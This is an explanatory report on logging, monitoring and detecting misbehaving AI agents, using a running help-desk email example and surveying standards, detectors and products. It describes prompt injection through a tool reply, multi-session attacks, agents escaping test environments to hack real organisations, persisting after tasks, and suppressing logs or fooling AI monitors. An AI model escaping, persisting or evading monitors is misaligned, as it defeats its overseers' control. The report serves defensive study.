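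Booth and colleagues say their project might explore tracking the origin of user prompts and input data, so that a system can use this information when it decides whether to allow an action. If the help-desk system recorded that part of the draft came from the tracking reply, an investigator could examine that reply as a possible cause. However, none of the five identity standards was designed to record where data came from.

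### What NIST asked, and what it has done since

One of the concept paper's two questions on auditing and non-repudiation is how to make agents log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Actions are easier to log this way, because the framework and the receiving systems can each record a tool call without relying on the model's description of it. The only record of an agent's intent is text that the model wrote about itself. A tamper-proof log would prove that nobody altered that text later, but not that it was accurate.

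The other question is how to tie an agent's actions to human authorisation so that nobody can later deny responsibility for them (non-repudiation). A company could have Ruiz approve each email and keep a signed record of the click. But people stop reading approval requests when they get too many, a problem that NIST's August post compares to attackers flooding people with login notifications until somebody accepts one. A signed approval therefore proves that Ruiz's account approved the email, but it is weak evidence that Ruiz read and understood it.

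The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on 10 November. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the work, now offers a summary of them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The number shows wide interest but not agreement. NIST's August post concluded that today's standards are the foundation for agents' identity systems, and several commenters disagreed. One argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Another, from a company with a rival design, argued that identity systems need a new foundation because agents working across organisations inherit many hidden dependencies on other people's infrastructure.

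The August post was mostly a list of bad habits to avoid: shared credentials, static keys, broad access, agents on users' local accounts and too many approval requests. The next post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), was meant to cover the principles behind durable designs. It appeared on 27 October with four NIST staff as authors. Such posts are non-binding advice from the project's staff.

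In November, NIST still described the demonstration project as planned. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example systems that the centre has built in its laboratories from commercially available technology. The first stage will cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The help-desk company could therefore expect help with its own agent and database, but not much with an unknown customer's agent that writes in about a late order. NIST acknowledges that businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from a human customer.

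### Objections to an identity for every agent

A separate identity clearly makes sense for the help-desk agent, which may run for years, but it is harder to justify for a sub-agent that spends four minutes on a draft. Booth and colleagues ask whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or should last only for a task. If all drafting sub-agents shared one fixed identity, the log could not distinguish two that ran in the same minute. Giving each sub-agent a new identity would solve this, but a log entry from March would then name an identity that existed for only four minutes. In June that entry would be useless unless the company had recorded which parent started the sub-agent, for which ticket and with which prompt.

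SPIFFE gives identities to running programs, but a sub-agent is sometimes just a second context window inside the same program as its parent. The attestation service would then identify both as one program. The framework would have to report which of its agents made a call, and an attacker who controlled the framework could falsify that report. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent, which suits agents that run as separate programs better than sub-agents that share their parent's.

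A company must also issue, update and revoke the cryptographic key for each identity that has one, and how to do this is another of the concept paper's open questions. If the help-desk agent handled 500 tickets a day and started one sub-agent for each, the company would need 500 new identities a day, more than any administrator could manage by hand. Automatic issue makes this feasible, and credentials that expire within minutes leave little to revoke. But anyone who takes over the issuing service can create agents that every other system will accept, so the service is a new asset the company must protect. Automatic issue is still safer than leaving keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs, which NIST notes people often do. Anyone with access to those files can copy the credentials.

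Privacy is a more fundamental objection because it applies even if the technology works perfectly. Flanagan asks why people want to identify agents, and how identifying them affects the people they act for. A token that names Ruiz is useful inside the help-desk company. But if the agent also presents it to the delivery company with every tracking request, the delivery company learns which employee is dealing with which parcel, and over a few months it could work out Ruiz's hours and workload. A permanent identifier for a member of the public's personal agent would let different businesses link that person's shopping, appointments and questions about symptoms.

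OpenID Connect can already partly solve this by giving each outside service a different identifier for the same person. The delivery company would then see a code that means nothing elsewhere. But if the late-order email led to a dispute, the two companies could match their records only with help from the sign-on system that issued the code.

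## What do ordinary logs and alerts show of an agent's work?

Even a log entry that names both Ruiz and the help-desk agent records only one system's part of the work. To learn how an internal note ended up in the customer's email, an investigator has to combine entries from several systems, most of which the company set up before it had an agent.

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue covers system monitoring in SI-4, a system and information integrity (SI) control. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-4 Mappings* explain that external monitoring observes events at a system's outer interfaces, while internal monitoring observes events within it. Companies monitor their systems with intrusion detection, malware protection, scanners, and software that watches audit records and network traffic. These tools can cover the machines and services around an agent, but they do not record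 why the model chose a tool call.

### Seven records of one email

The table shows what seven common sources would usually record about the email if the agent has its own account. Products and settings vary.

| Source | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (the server that runs the agent) | The framework's process, the files it opened and the connections it made | Which ticket a connection served, and which agent made it if parent and sub-agent share a process |
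| Network | Which addresses the server contacted, when, and how much data passed | The content, which encryption usually hides |
| Identity provider (the company's sign-on system) | Ruiz's login and the agent's tokens | What the agent did with a token afterwards |
| Database | The account, the query and the time | The request behind the query, and where the data went next |
| Email service | Sender, recipient, time and often the subject line | Where each sentence of the message came from |
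| Model provider | The API key, model, time and amount of text, and sometimes the prompts and replies | Whether the framework carried out the tool calls that the model requested |
| Framework | Prompts, tool calls and results, if someone has switched on detailed logging | What happened inside the delivery company's service, and often the sub-agent's intermediate steps |

Only the framework handles the employee's request, the customer's file and the tracking reply together, so its log is the best place to see how they are connected. Many companies lack such records. The cloud provider AWS (2026) lists prompts and replies, the history of model versions and traces of agents' decisions among the evidence its customers lack, and warns that evidence not collected before an incident will not exist afterwards. AWS has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells services that store logs,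 but the warning does apply to the help-desk company. If the parcel arrived overnight, the tracking service would give a different reply the next morning, and without a log nobody could recover the one the agent read.

Without the framework's log, an investigator can try to match entries by time. If the agent was working on only one ticket, a database query logged at 10:02 and an email logged by the mail server at 10:03 probably belong together. But an agent handling tickets for forty employees would produce several queries and emails in those two minutes, and neither log would normally contain a ticket number to match them by.

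### When every event looks normal

Security analysts often have to piece together an attack from separate events. *AgentSOC* (2026), a proposal for automating this work, uses the example of an attacker who logs in with a finance analyst's stolen password. Over the next few minutes, the monitoring system raises separate alerts for suspicious commands, irregular authentication, signs of credential theft, and a connection to a database server the analyst has never used. In a conventional SIEM, a security analyst has to connect these four alerts by hand, which usually takes several minutes. The help-desk email, however, might not produce any alerts to start from.

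Suppose the agent looks up the customer, queries the delivery company and sends an email that quotes the internal note. All seven logs would look much the same as after a harmless reply, except any that keep the message text. Now suppose an instruction in the tracking reply leads the agent to open a second customer's file before it writes the email. The agent has permission to do so and opens hundreds of files a day. The order is unusual because the agent opened the file after the tracking reply, for a customer with no connection to the ticket. A monitoring system can detect that only if the events are linked to their tickets.

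The problem is worse when an attack extends over several sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes attacks in which no single message contains anything a filter would reject. One session leaves something that a later session picks up, such as a note in the agent's memory, a changed database row or a file in a shared folder, often with no link to the prompt that produced it. Confidential information can also lose its label. Once an agent has summarised a secret setting as ordinary prose in a weekly digest, a log will show only that someone later sent out a digest.

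Azarafrooz's real-world example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. An agent carried out roughly 80–90% of a multi-stage intrusion after the attackers convinced it, over many sessions, that it was doing authorised security testing. Azarafrooz says each step was harmless in isolation. The case is good evidence against safeguards that judge one message at a time, but weaker evidence about ordinary company logs, because the attackers ran the agent themselves and the victims were other organisations.

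### Missing steps and unread logs

An agent does much of its work through tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that these tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary, where the company running the agent doesn't collect events. The delivery company's tracking service is one such tool. The help-desk company can record what it sent and what came back, but only the delivery company knows whether it stored the customer's name or passed it to a subcontractor. The agencies add that a compromised agent could use a tool to move data out unnoticed, and that a faulty tool could leak data even without an attacker.

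A company sees even less if a supplier hosts the whole agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, points out that one AI platform may have legitimate access to the data of hundreds of client organisations. It adds that no client can see patterns across organisations, and that the supplier has no obligation to disclose them. If the same manipulated tracking reply reached agents at forty companies, each company might see one odd email and treat it as a mistake.

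Sub-agents create gaps in the company's own logs. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may start secondary tasks or sub-agents that operators cannot always see. If the help-desk framework logs only the parent agent's conversation, the sub-agent's query will appear in the database log without a matching entry in the framework log. An investigator who compares the two logs can at least tell that a step is missing.

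IT staff often diagnose a fault by making it happen again, but an agent might not act the same way twice. Ten reruns of Ruiz's request might produce ten harmless emails, and the cause of the fault could still be there.

Even complete logs can be hard to read. *NLLog* (2026) describes enterprise systems that emit millions of events a day, in many formats and in terse, cryptic messages. To make the wording clearer, it rewrites each type of message as a plain sentence before an analyst sees it. This works because conventional log lines follow fixed templates in which only details such as the address change.

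Agent logs, by contrast, are difficult to work with because they are very large. The Five Eyes agencies attribute their size to long reasoning chains and contextual data, much of it repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. Some of the repetition occurs because the framework sends the growing text back to the model on every round. If each round adds 1,000 words, ten rounds produce prompts of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 words. A log that keeps every prompt in full then holds 55,000 words, of which only 10,000 are new. At 500 such tickets a day, the logs would grow by 27.5 million words daily.

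The agencies still want comprehensive logs of user prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They recommend storage-efficient methods that keep "critical information", but leave companies to decide what is critical. The useful detail in one log may be a sentence in a tracking reply that would look like clutter in any other log. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them, so someone may read even a clear log too late to stop the email.

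### Rules and baselines

Software therefore has to do most of the initial log review. A rule-based alert checks one or more events against a prewritten condition, such as ten failed logins within five minutes. Rules are easy to explain and test, but they catch only what their author anticipated. Many look for signs that the wrong person is using an account, such as a login from a new country. An agent that obeys a planted instruction gives no such sign, because it uses its own valid token from its usual server.

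A company can write rules for agents too, such as one against the help-desk agent opening the file of a customer who is not on the current ticket. To apply that rule, the monitoring system needs both the ticket number and the customer number, but the database log usually has only the customer number.

A behavioural baseline is built from past activity instead, so no one has to predict the attack. In its simplest form, the software counts something over a few weeks, calculates the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the counts usually vary), and raises an alert when a new count is, say, more than three standard deviations above the mean.

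This works less well for an agent, because its normal activity can vary much more than an employee's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruiz opens an average of 40 customer files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. If an attacker used Ruiz's account to open 60 more, the total of 100 would be 12 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the agent opens an average of 500 files a day, with a standard deviation of 120 because the number of tickets varies so much. The same 60 files would raise its count by half a standard deviation, as an ordinary busy day might. A separate baseline for each employee the agent serves would help, but only if the log records the employee's name.

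An agent's choices add more variation. Yagubyan found that the arguments of its tool calls often differ between runs of the same task. A baseline strict enough to flag a strange argument would therefore also flag many harmless ones. A new model version or an edited prompt might suddenly shift the whole pattern. The security team could then either tolerate false alarms or retrain the software on recent activity, which might include an attack.

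Attackers can also imitate normal behaviour. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) discusses automated processes that work quietly and steadily for long periods, until a detector classifies them as normal. It notes that such behaviour may still be implausible for a human user. If Ruiz's account reads files at even intervals all night, a program is probably using it. But this clue no longer helps once the agent has its own account, because a company expects a program to work steadily at night.

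The Five Eyes agencies point to the same weakness in cases where an attacker has taken over a trusted agent's identity. Detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss the deception until a confirmed anomaly appears. The agencies still recommend monitoring that uses both rules and baselines and can pause an agent as well as raise an alert. They also advise companies to flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and to check its reports against system logs using several independent monitors. If the help-desk agent reports opening one file but the database recorded two, the mismatch is worth investigating even if the day's total looks normal.

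Other proposals change what the baseline measures. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) suggests learning how agents normally work together, so that monitors can flag suspiciously coordinated tool calls or data flows. A machine learning engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* recommended watching for changes in which tools an agent prefers. For example, a coding agent that saves less work while running far more code would stand out in internal logs. This is the engineer's judgement, and the study did not test this method of detection.

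### What detectors have achieved in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute wrote on 2 December 2026 that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood". Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A few studies have measured parts of monitorability.

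*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline from the order and content of an agent's tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools records each call's input, output and place in the sequence, so the method does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning. The software infers from past runs which tools must come before others and which can be called in either order. In the paper's example, a clinic's agent looks up symptom keywords and analyses the patient's description before it calls a department's tool. If a patient has ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the software accepts calls to the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order.

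Each new run has to pass two checks. A run fails the structural check if the agent calls a department's tool before it looks up the symptoms. It fails the semantic check if the steps come in a familiar order but the content makes no sense, as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The help-desk agent's lookup of a second customer's file could fail the structural check if normal runs never include a file lookup after a tracking reply. An email that quotes the internal note would pass the structural check, and the semantic check would catch it only if the software had learned what may go into an email.

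Liu and colleagues tested the method on healthcare and corporate procurement, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. It achieved F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of abnormal runs that set off an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 0.93 means that precision and recall are both at least about 0.87. The method also detected attacks by a technology company's red team, staff who simulate attacks.

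These results are good, but they don't directly show how many false alarms a company would get in daily use. Abnormal runs made up almost a fifth of the dataset, and they are presumably much rarer in a company's own traffic. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 95% of abnormal runs and wrongly flag 2% of normal ones. If the help-desk agent has 500 runs a day and one in 5,000 is abnormal, that detector would raise about ten false alarms a day, or 100 for every real incident. An analyst could check ten alarms a day, but might stop taking them seriously after a few weeks.

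Another limitation is that new runs can add to the relationships between tools that TraceAegis has learned, but cannot remove any. If the runs it learned from included an attack, TraceAegis could keep treating the attack sequence as normal.

Azarafrooz tested whether a language model can find attacks that extend over several sessions. One detector judged each session separately, and another read every incoming message from all sessions in chronological order, in a single long prompt. The two test sets had 54 scenarios each. The harder set, in which a program had softened the attacks' wording, included 12 scenarios that nobody could recognise from one session alone. Both detectors lost about half their recall on the harder set, although the text fitted easily into the model's context window. A model can therefore miss an attack even when it has the complete record.

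A third detector, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments from earlier sessions, maintained its recall on both sets. Azarafrooz, who works for the security company Intrinsec AI, proposed this design. The test used one family of models with untuned prompts. Azarafrooz presents the result as a sign of a general pattern and says it does not predict detection rates on real traffic.

Azarafrooz also makes a theoretical case for watching prompts instead of logs. An attacker's goal (G) shapes the prompt (P), the prompt shapes what the agent executes (E), and execution produces the log (L). Information about the goal can get lost at each step, but no step can add any:

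I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

Here I(G; L) is the mutual information between the goal and the log, which measures how much the log reveals about the goal. The inequality is a standard result, but it applies only if the attacker's goal enters through the prompt. In the help-desk example, Ruiz's prompt is harmless and the harmful instruction arrives later, in the tracking reply, so a log that includes this reply would reveal more about the attacker than the prompt does. The prompt also cannot show whether a planned action took place.

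*TrajAD* (2026) trains a small language model to check an agent's steps as it works and halt the agent before its next step if something looks wrong. The help-desk company could then stop the email instead of explaining it the next day, although a false alarm would delay the reply to a customer.

### Agent 365 and Defender XDR

Microsoft sells one of the products that try to bring these records together. Defender XDR detects threats across a company's devices, accounts and email, and Agent 365 is Microsoft's control system for agents. On 3 November 2026, the security company Compass Security published a guide to using the two together. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, explains that what a security team can see depends on how someone built the agent and where it runs:

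| Kind of agent | Where its activity appears | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool | Defender | A separate setting turns on checks of each tool call |
| Built in Microsoft Foundry or Copilot Agent Builder | Defender | The company has connected Agent 365 |
| Built with another company's tools | Defender | The developer used the Agent 365 software kit |
| Coding or desktop agent on an employee's device | Defender, through its endpoint sensor | The sensor supports the product, and the device runs a beta version of Defender |
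| Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot themselves | Purview, Microsoft's auditing product | A connector can copy the records to Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM |

Some of these features may also require an Agent 365 add-on or the more expensive E7 licence, so two companies running the same agent could see different amounts of its work.

Each agent that Agent 365 manages gets an Entra Agent ID, an entry in the company's directory with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. The ID links the agent's records across Defender, the directory and the Microsoft 365 administration pages. An agent built with an open-source framework and never connected to Agent 365 would lack this link, and Defender might show little more than an ordinary program on a server.

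If the help-desk company had built its agent in Copilot Studio and switched on the relevant setting, Defender would inspect each tool call before it ran, and could block a suspicious one and alert the security team. The default rules only record suspicious activity, so Scalzi suggests adding a rule that blocks it for all agents. Another setting collects excerpts of the prompts that users exchange with an agent. Microsoft says it redacts sensitive information from these excerpts, which protects customers but could also remove text an investigator needs.

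The division between Copilot and agents could confuse an investigator. If Ruiz asked Microsoft 365 Copilot itself to answer the customer, the audit record would be in Purview, but if he used an agent that a colleague had built on Copilot, the activity would appear in Defender. Sentinel can hold both sets of records, but someone has to set up the connector first.

For agents on employees' devices, Defender has two settings. One collects data through interfaces that the agent's maker provides, and the other inspects network requests from agents without such an interface. Scalzi lists four supported products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. The standard policy in Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing devices, turns on only data collection. Network inspection needs a separate script, so an administrator who used the policy alone could easily assume that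 both were running.

Scalzi's guide covers how to set up the product and respond to alerts, so it is not evidence of how many attacks Defender would catch. The details may also change quickly, as Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced further changes to Defender and Sentinel two weeks later, including some for securing agents.

### The October 2026 incident practices

Makers of the most capable models have also had monitoring failures. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed cases over the summer in which models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. Such a broad guess suggests the logs were inadequate.

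In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Hale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices are especially relevant to models that are not yet on the market or that have reduced safeguards.

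The agencies tell organisations to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors. Their technical controls reduce how much there is to monitor by allowing an agent to reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway, and to communicate with other agents only through intended channels. The agencies also tell organisations to look for places where an agent could persist after a task ends, copy a model's weights, or run a model unmonitored.

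Monitoring systems need protection because agents may interfere with them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Monitoring systems can have both. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warns that anyone who can suppress or alter logs can make a compromised agent look harmless.

A monitor that is itself a language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection. Azarafrooz describes messages that are harmless one by one but form an injection when the monitoring model reads them together. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors during testing because there is too much data for people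 to sift through.

At the response stage, the agencies call on organisations to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and to stop the unwanted activity. These aims can conflict, because shutting down an agent may erase the text it was working from, while leaving it running to preserve that text may allow more harm. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which an organisation discards after a task, so any evidence has to be saved elsewhere first.

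The document defines its central term, "SI control incident", narrowly, as an incident in which an agent took significant uninstructed actions that compromised its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies treat actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, so an injection is not the primary cause of a control incident. The help-desk agent's email might qualify if the agent disclosed the note on its own initiative, but not if it followed an instruction in the tracking reply, although the company might still have an ordinary cybersecurity incident in that case. The company would need the tracking reply to tell which happened, and most of the seven logs do not contain it.

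Much of the document goes beyond what a help-desk company needs, since such a company has no model weights to protect. Other parts would suit it well, such as deciding in advance what counts as an incident, running drills and giving outsiders a way to report problems. In the example, after all, the customer noticed the disclosure before any monitoring system did.

More general guidance is still in preparation. NIST discussed AI incidents with more than 400 participants at a workshop in May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes monitoring, evidence collection and an update of SP 800-61, the incident response guide that organisations already use for conventional systems.

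## What new instrumentation is proposed, and what does it cost?

The help-desk company's seven logs have no shared reference that ties a file lookup, a tracking reply and an email to one ticket. Developers and researchers have proposed three places to create that link. The framework can report its own steps, a gateway can check each tool call before the tool runs, and the operating system can observe the agent's program. The choice affects what the company can see and which software it has to trust.

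### Inside the framework

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for telemetry, the event data that programs emit for monitoring. Its basic record is a span, which lists one operation's name, its start and end times, and the operation that started it. The spans from one request share an identifier and form a trace. An engineer can follow the request between programs as long as each program passes the identifier on.

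The project is developing standard names and fields for agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent and giving it work. With both in use, the late-order email might produce these spans:

| Span | Usual fields | Fields the company has to switch on |
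|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent helpdesk-agent | Agent's name, ID and version, conversation ID, model | System prompt, messages, list of available tools |
| chat (one for each round) | Model requested, model that replied, length of prompt and reply | Text of prompt and reply |
| execute_tool look_up_customer | Tool's name and description, call ID | Customer number, contents of the file |
| execute_tool track_parcel | Tool's name and description, call ID | Tracking number, delivery company's reply |
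| invoke_agent drafting-agent | Sub-agent's name, ID and version, model | Sub-agent's prompt and messages |
| execute_tool send_email | Tool's name and description, call ID | Recipient, body of the email |

This trace would fill several gaps in the older logs. The sub-agent has its own span even if it runs in the same process as its parent. The trace includes the tool description as the model received it that day, which matters if the delivery company has since rewritten it. If the supplier's reply names a different model from the one requested, the company can tell that its inventory entry is out of date.

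The default settings leave out most of what the agent read and wrote, because that text is often long and sensitive. The trace would therefore show that the agent looked up two customers for one ticket and sent an email, but not which customers it looked up or who received the email. To get an alert whenever the agent opens the file of a customer who isn't on the ticket, a company has to turn on argument recording.

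OpenTelemetry lets developers leave this text out, put it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. It recommends separate storage for live systems that produce a lot of telemetry or handle sensitive data, since a company can then restrict who reads the text without restricting who reads the trace. But its conventions do not yet include a common way to write the reference.

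Sampling can also leave gaps. To save money, companies often keep only a share of their traces, which is enough to measure average speed. But if the help-desk company keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that it has discarded the trace of the email it needs. OpenTelemetry's design for separate storage allows for this by letting a developer add a function that saves the text whether or not the system keeps the span.

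The conventions are better suited to finding faults than to establishing who was responsible. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* introduces them with the example of an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. A trace can show whether the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts caused the delay. The standard fields for a tool call do not include who approved it or which employee the agent was serving. A developer could add such fields, but another company's software might not recognise them. Nian and colleagues say that monitoring dashboards in general can record every prompt and tool name but still omit approvals and the caller's identity.

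All of these conventions still have "Development" status, so their names and fields may change. The project moved them out of its main collection in June 2026, according to Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now only directs readers to the new location. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, reported that the new collection had no official release as of 21 August.

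OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep the old format as the default until a user chooses the new one. Two agents in one company may therefore use different names for the same field, and an alert written for one name won't fire on the other agent's events. Security teams also need to check claims of compatibility, because some products put their own field names first and others use the standard names with the wrong type of data.

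Some frameworks now produce these records themselves. According to Microsoft's *Observability*, the company's Agent Framework emits traces, logs and metrics that follow the conventions, although a developer has to enable them. But of the projects that *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined, 40% had no log of security events, and 20% had structured records with times, user identities and details of each operation.

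Traces of this kind depend on the framework to report its own work. An attacker who controls the framework can omit or invent steps. Ordinary faults are probably more common than tampering. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry (2026) pointed out on its blog.

### At a gateway

A gateway can stop a tool call as well as record it, as in Aegis, an open-source system that Yuan, Su and Zhao present in *AEGIS* (2026). If the help-desk agent's model's reply includes a request to send an email, a small software library inside the agent's program detects the request, passes the tool's name and arguments to the gateway, and holds the call until the gateway returns a decision.

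The gateway first extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, paths to sensitive files and personal data. This content counts for more than the tool's name, so an attacker cannot get a dangerous call through just by giving the tool a harmless name. Finally, the gateway applies the company's own policies, such as a rule that the agent may not delete anything from a database.

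The gateway then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Whatever the decision, Aegis adds a signed record to a hash-linked log. Nian and colleagues, whose group built Aegis, say the record contains the tool's name, its full arguments and output, the time and the policy decision. Aegis records approvals as separate events, which OpenTelemetry's tool spans lack. But the record identifies the program that made the call more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it. For example, it might identify the drafting sub-agent without connecting it to Ruiz.

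Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, but they have to trust both the gateway and the library. The library is a weak point because it runs inside the agent's program, and Aegis cannot check calls that bypass the library. This may not matter much for a help-desk agent with three tools, but a coding agent that writes and runs its own scripts has many more ways to reach a file or a website directly.

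*ElephantBroker* (2026) reduces this risk by intercepting requests at more than one point. One check runs just before the framework executes a tool. Another runs on a proxy between the agent and its model, where it examines both prompts and replies, including requests for tool calls that the first check missed. To save time, the system stores each decision and reuses it when the agent calls the same tool with the same arguments. However, the same call is not always equally safe. For example, opening customer 4417's file is fine while that customer has a ticket but may not be a week later. The Five Eyes agencies warned about reusing stored decisions in ordinary permission checks.

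These checks mostly cover what the agent sends. The MCP gateway that Microsoft describes also inspects what tools send back, before the agent receives it. In the help-desk example, it might find a planted instruction in the tracking reply while the agent still had information about only the right customer. This inspection is still input filtering and has the same weakness against reworded instructions.

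### What 48 blocked attacks can show

Yuan and colleagues report that Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks, nine of them in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript and one in Go. They tested it on 48 attacks from seven categories, and it blocked all of them before the tool ran. They also sent it 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads, and it wrongly flagged six (1.2%).

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, but its failure rate could still be considerable. If the attacks were a random sample of those an agent will face, and Aegis misses a share *p* of such attacks, its chance of blocking all 48 is (1 − *p*)^48. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.06, so the result is consistent with a system that misses roughly one attack in 17.

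The true figure could be much higher, because the sample was not random. The researchers took the attacks from techniques that OWASP and earlier benchmarks had already described, and wrote the patterns to catch such techniques. The test therefore shows that the patterns work on known attacks, including ones hidden deep inside the arguments, but not how Aegis would fare against an attacker who can reword each failed attempt. PIGuard had the same perfect record against fixed attacks in the *AutoDojo* tests but did much worse once the attacks adapted. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns may miss new variants.

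All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that used "or" in a search condition, which resembles a common database attack. If the help-desk agent made 1,500 tool calls a day and the 1.2% rate held, staff would have 18 false alarms a day to deal with. The rate at another company would depend on how often its agents write such queries. An agent that only looks up customer numbers might cause no false alarms, while one that writes database reports might cause far more. An administrator can relax the rule for one tool without switching it off everywhere.

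Aegis would probably not have prevented the disclosure in the help-desk email, because its patterns match fixed formats and an internal note has none. One of its personal-data patterns matches email addresses, and every legitimate call to the email tool contains one, so the company might have to adjust that rule before it could use the gateway. The record of the call would still be useful the next morning, because it would contain the email's text and show that the call had triggered no policy.

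Nian and colleagues conclude from the test that developers can check calls in advance, support approvals and produce structured records without much delay. They do not claim that one such layer makes agents safe, and this caution seems right for a study of this size. They call for independent replication because their evidence comes from tools their own group developed, and they note that the group has not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system with these tools.

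### In the operating system

A framework can log that an agent ran a script without logging what the script did, while an ordinary system monitor can record that a process wrote to a file, but not why. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this the "semantic gap" and try to close it by observing the agent from outside.

Their system uses eBPF, a technology that lets an administrator run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A monitor in the kernel can therefore observe these actions without relying on the agent's framework to report them or requiring changes to the agent's code.

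AgentSight collects two streams of events. The first contains the text that passes between the agent and its model. Encryption hides this text on the network, so AgentSight reads it on the agent's machine by attaching probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt it. The second contains system activity, such as files opened, programs started and connections made. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and any programs it has started, directly or through other programs.

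The system then uses three clues to match the streams:

- Ancestry: the agent's process started the program that took the action, or started one of its predecessors.
- Timing: the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply from the model.
- Content: a file name, web address or command in the model's reply also appears in the system event.

AgentSight passes the combined record to a second language model, which looks for actions that don't fit the agent's task and explains what it finds. In one trial, a programming agent assigned to build a project read a web page containing a hidden instruction to send a sensitive system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the sequence a high-confidence attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

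In another trial, the system found a research agent that kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. It also followed six programming agents delaying one another by locking shared files. These trials show that the method can connect events across separate processes. They do not give a detection rate or a false alarm rate, because they included only one attack and no set of harmless runs for comparison.

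Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. The time to study a code repository rose from 127.98 to 132.33 seconds, or 3.4%. Writing code took 4.9% longer and compiling a repository took 0.4% longer, for an average increase of 2.9% across the three tasks. The paper's summary gives the overhead as less than 3%, though two of the three tasks exceeded that.

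These figures are somewhat less precise than they look. An agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, so three runs are too few to distinguish a one-second delay from ordinary variation. The second model works in the background and need not delay the agent, but each record it reads costs extra money.

AgentSight would only partly suit the help-desk agent. It could recover the tracking reply, because the framework sends that text to the model. But if one process handles tickets for forty employees, process ancestry can't link a file lookup to a particular ticket, and timing may not either, because several tickets may fall within the same half-second. A matching customer number could identify the ticket in some cases. Timing would also be no help if the agent stored a planted instruction in memory and acted on it the next day.

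The method requires control of the machine, so a company could not use it on an agent that a supplier hosts, or to see what happens inside the delivery company's service. It also depends on the kernel and anyone with administrator rights being trustworthy, so an agent with those rights might be able to switch the probes off. The second model could also be misled by planted instructions, since it reads any that the first one read.

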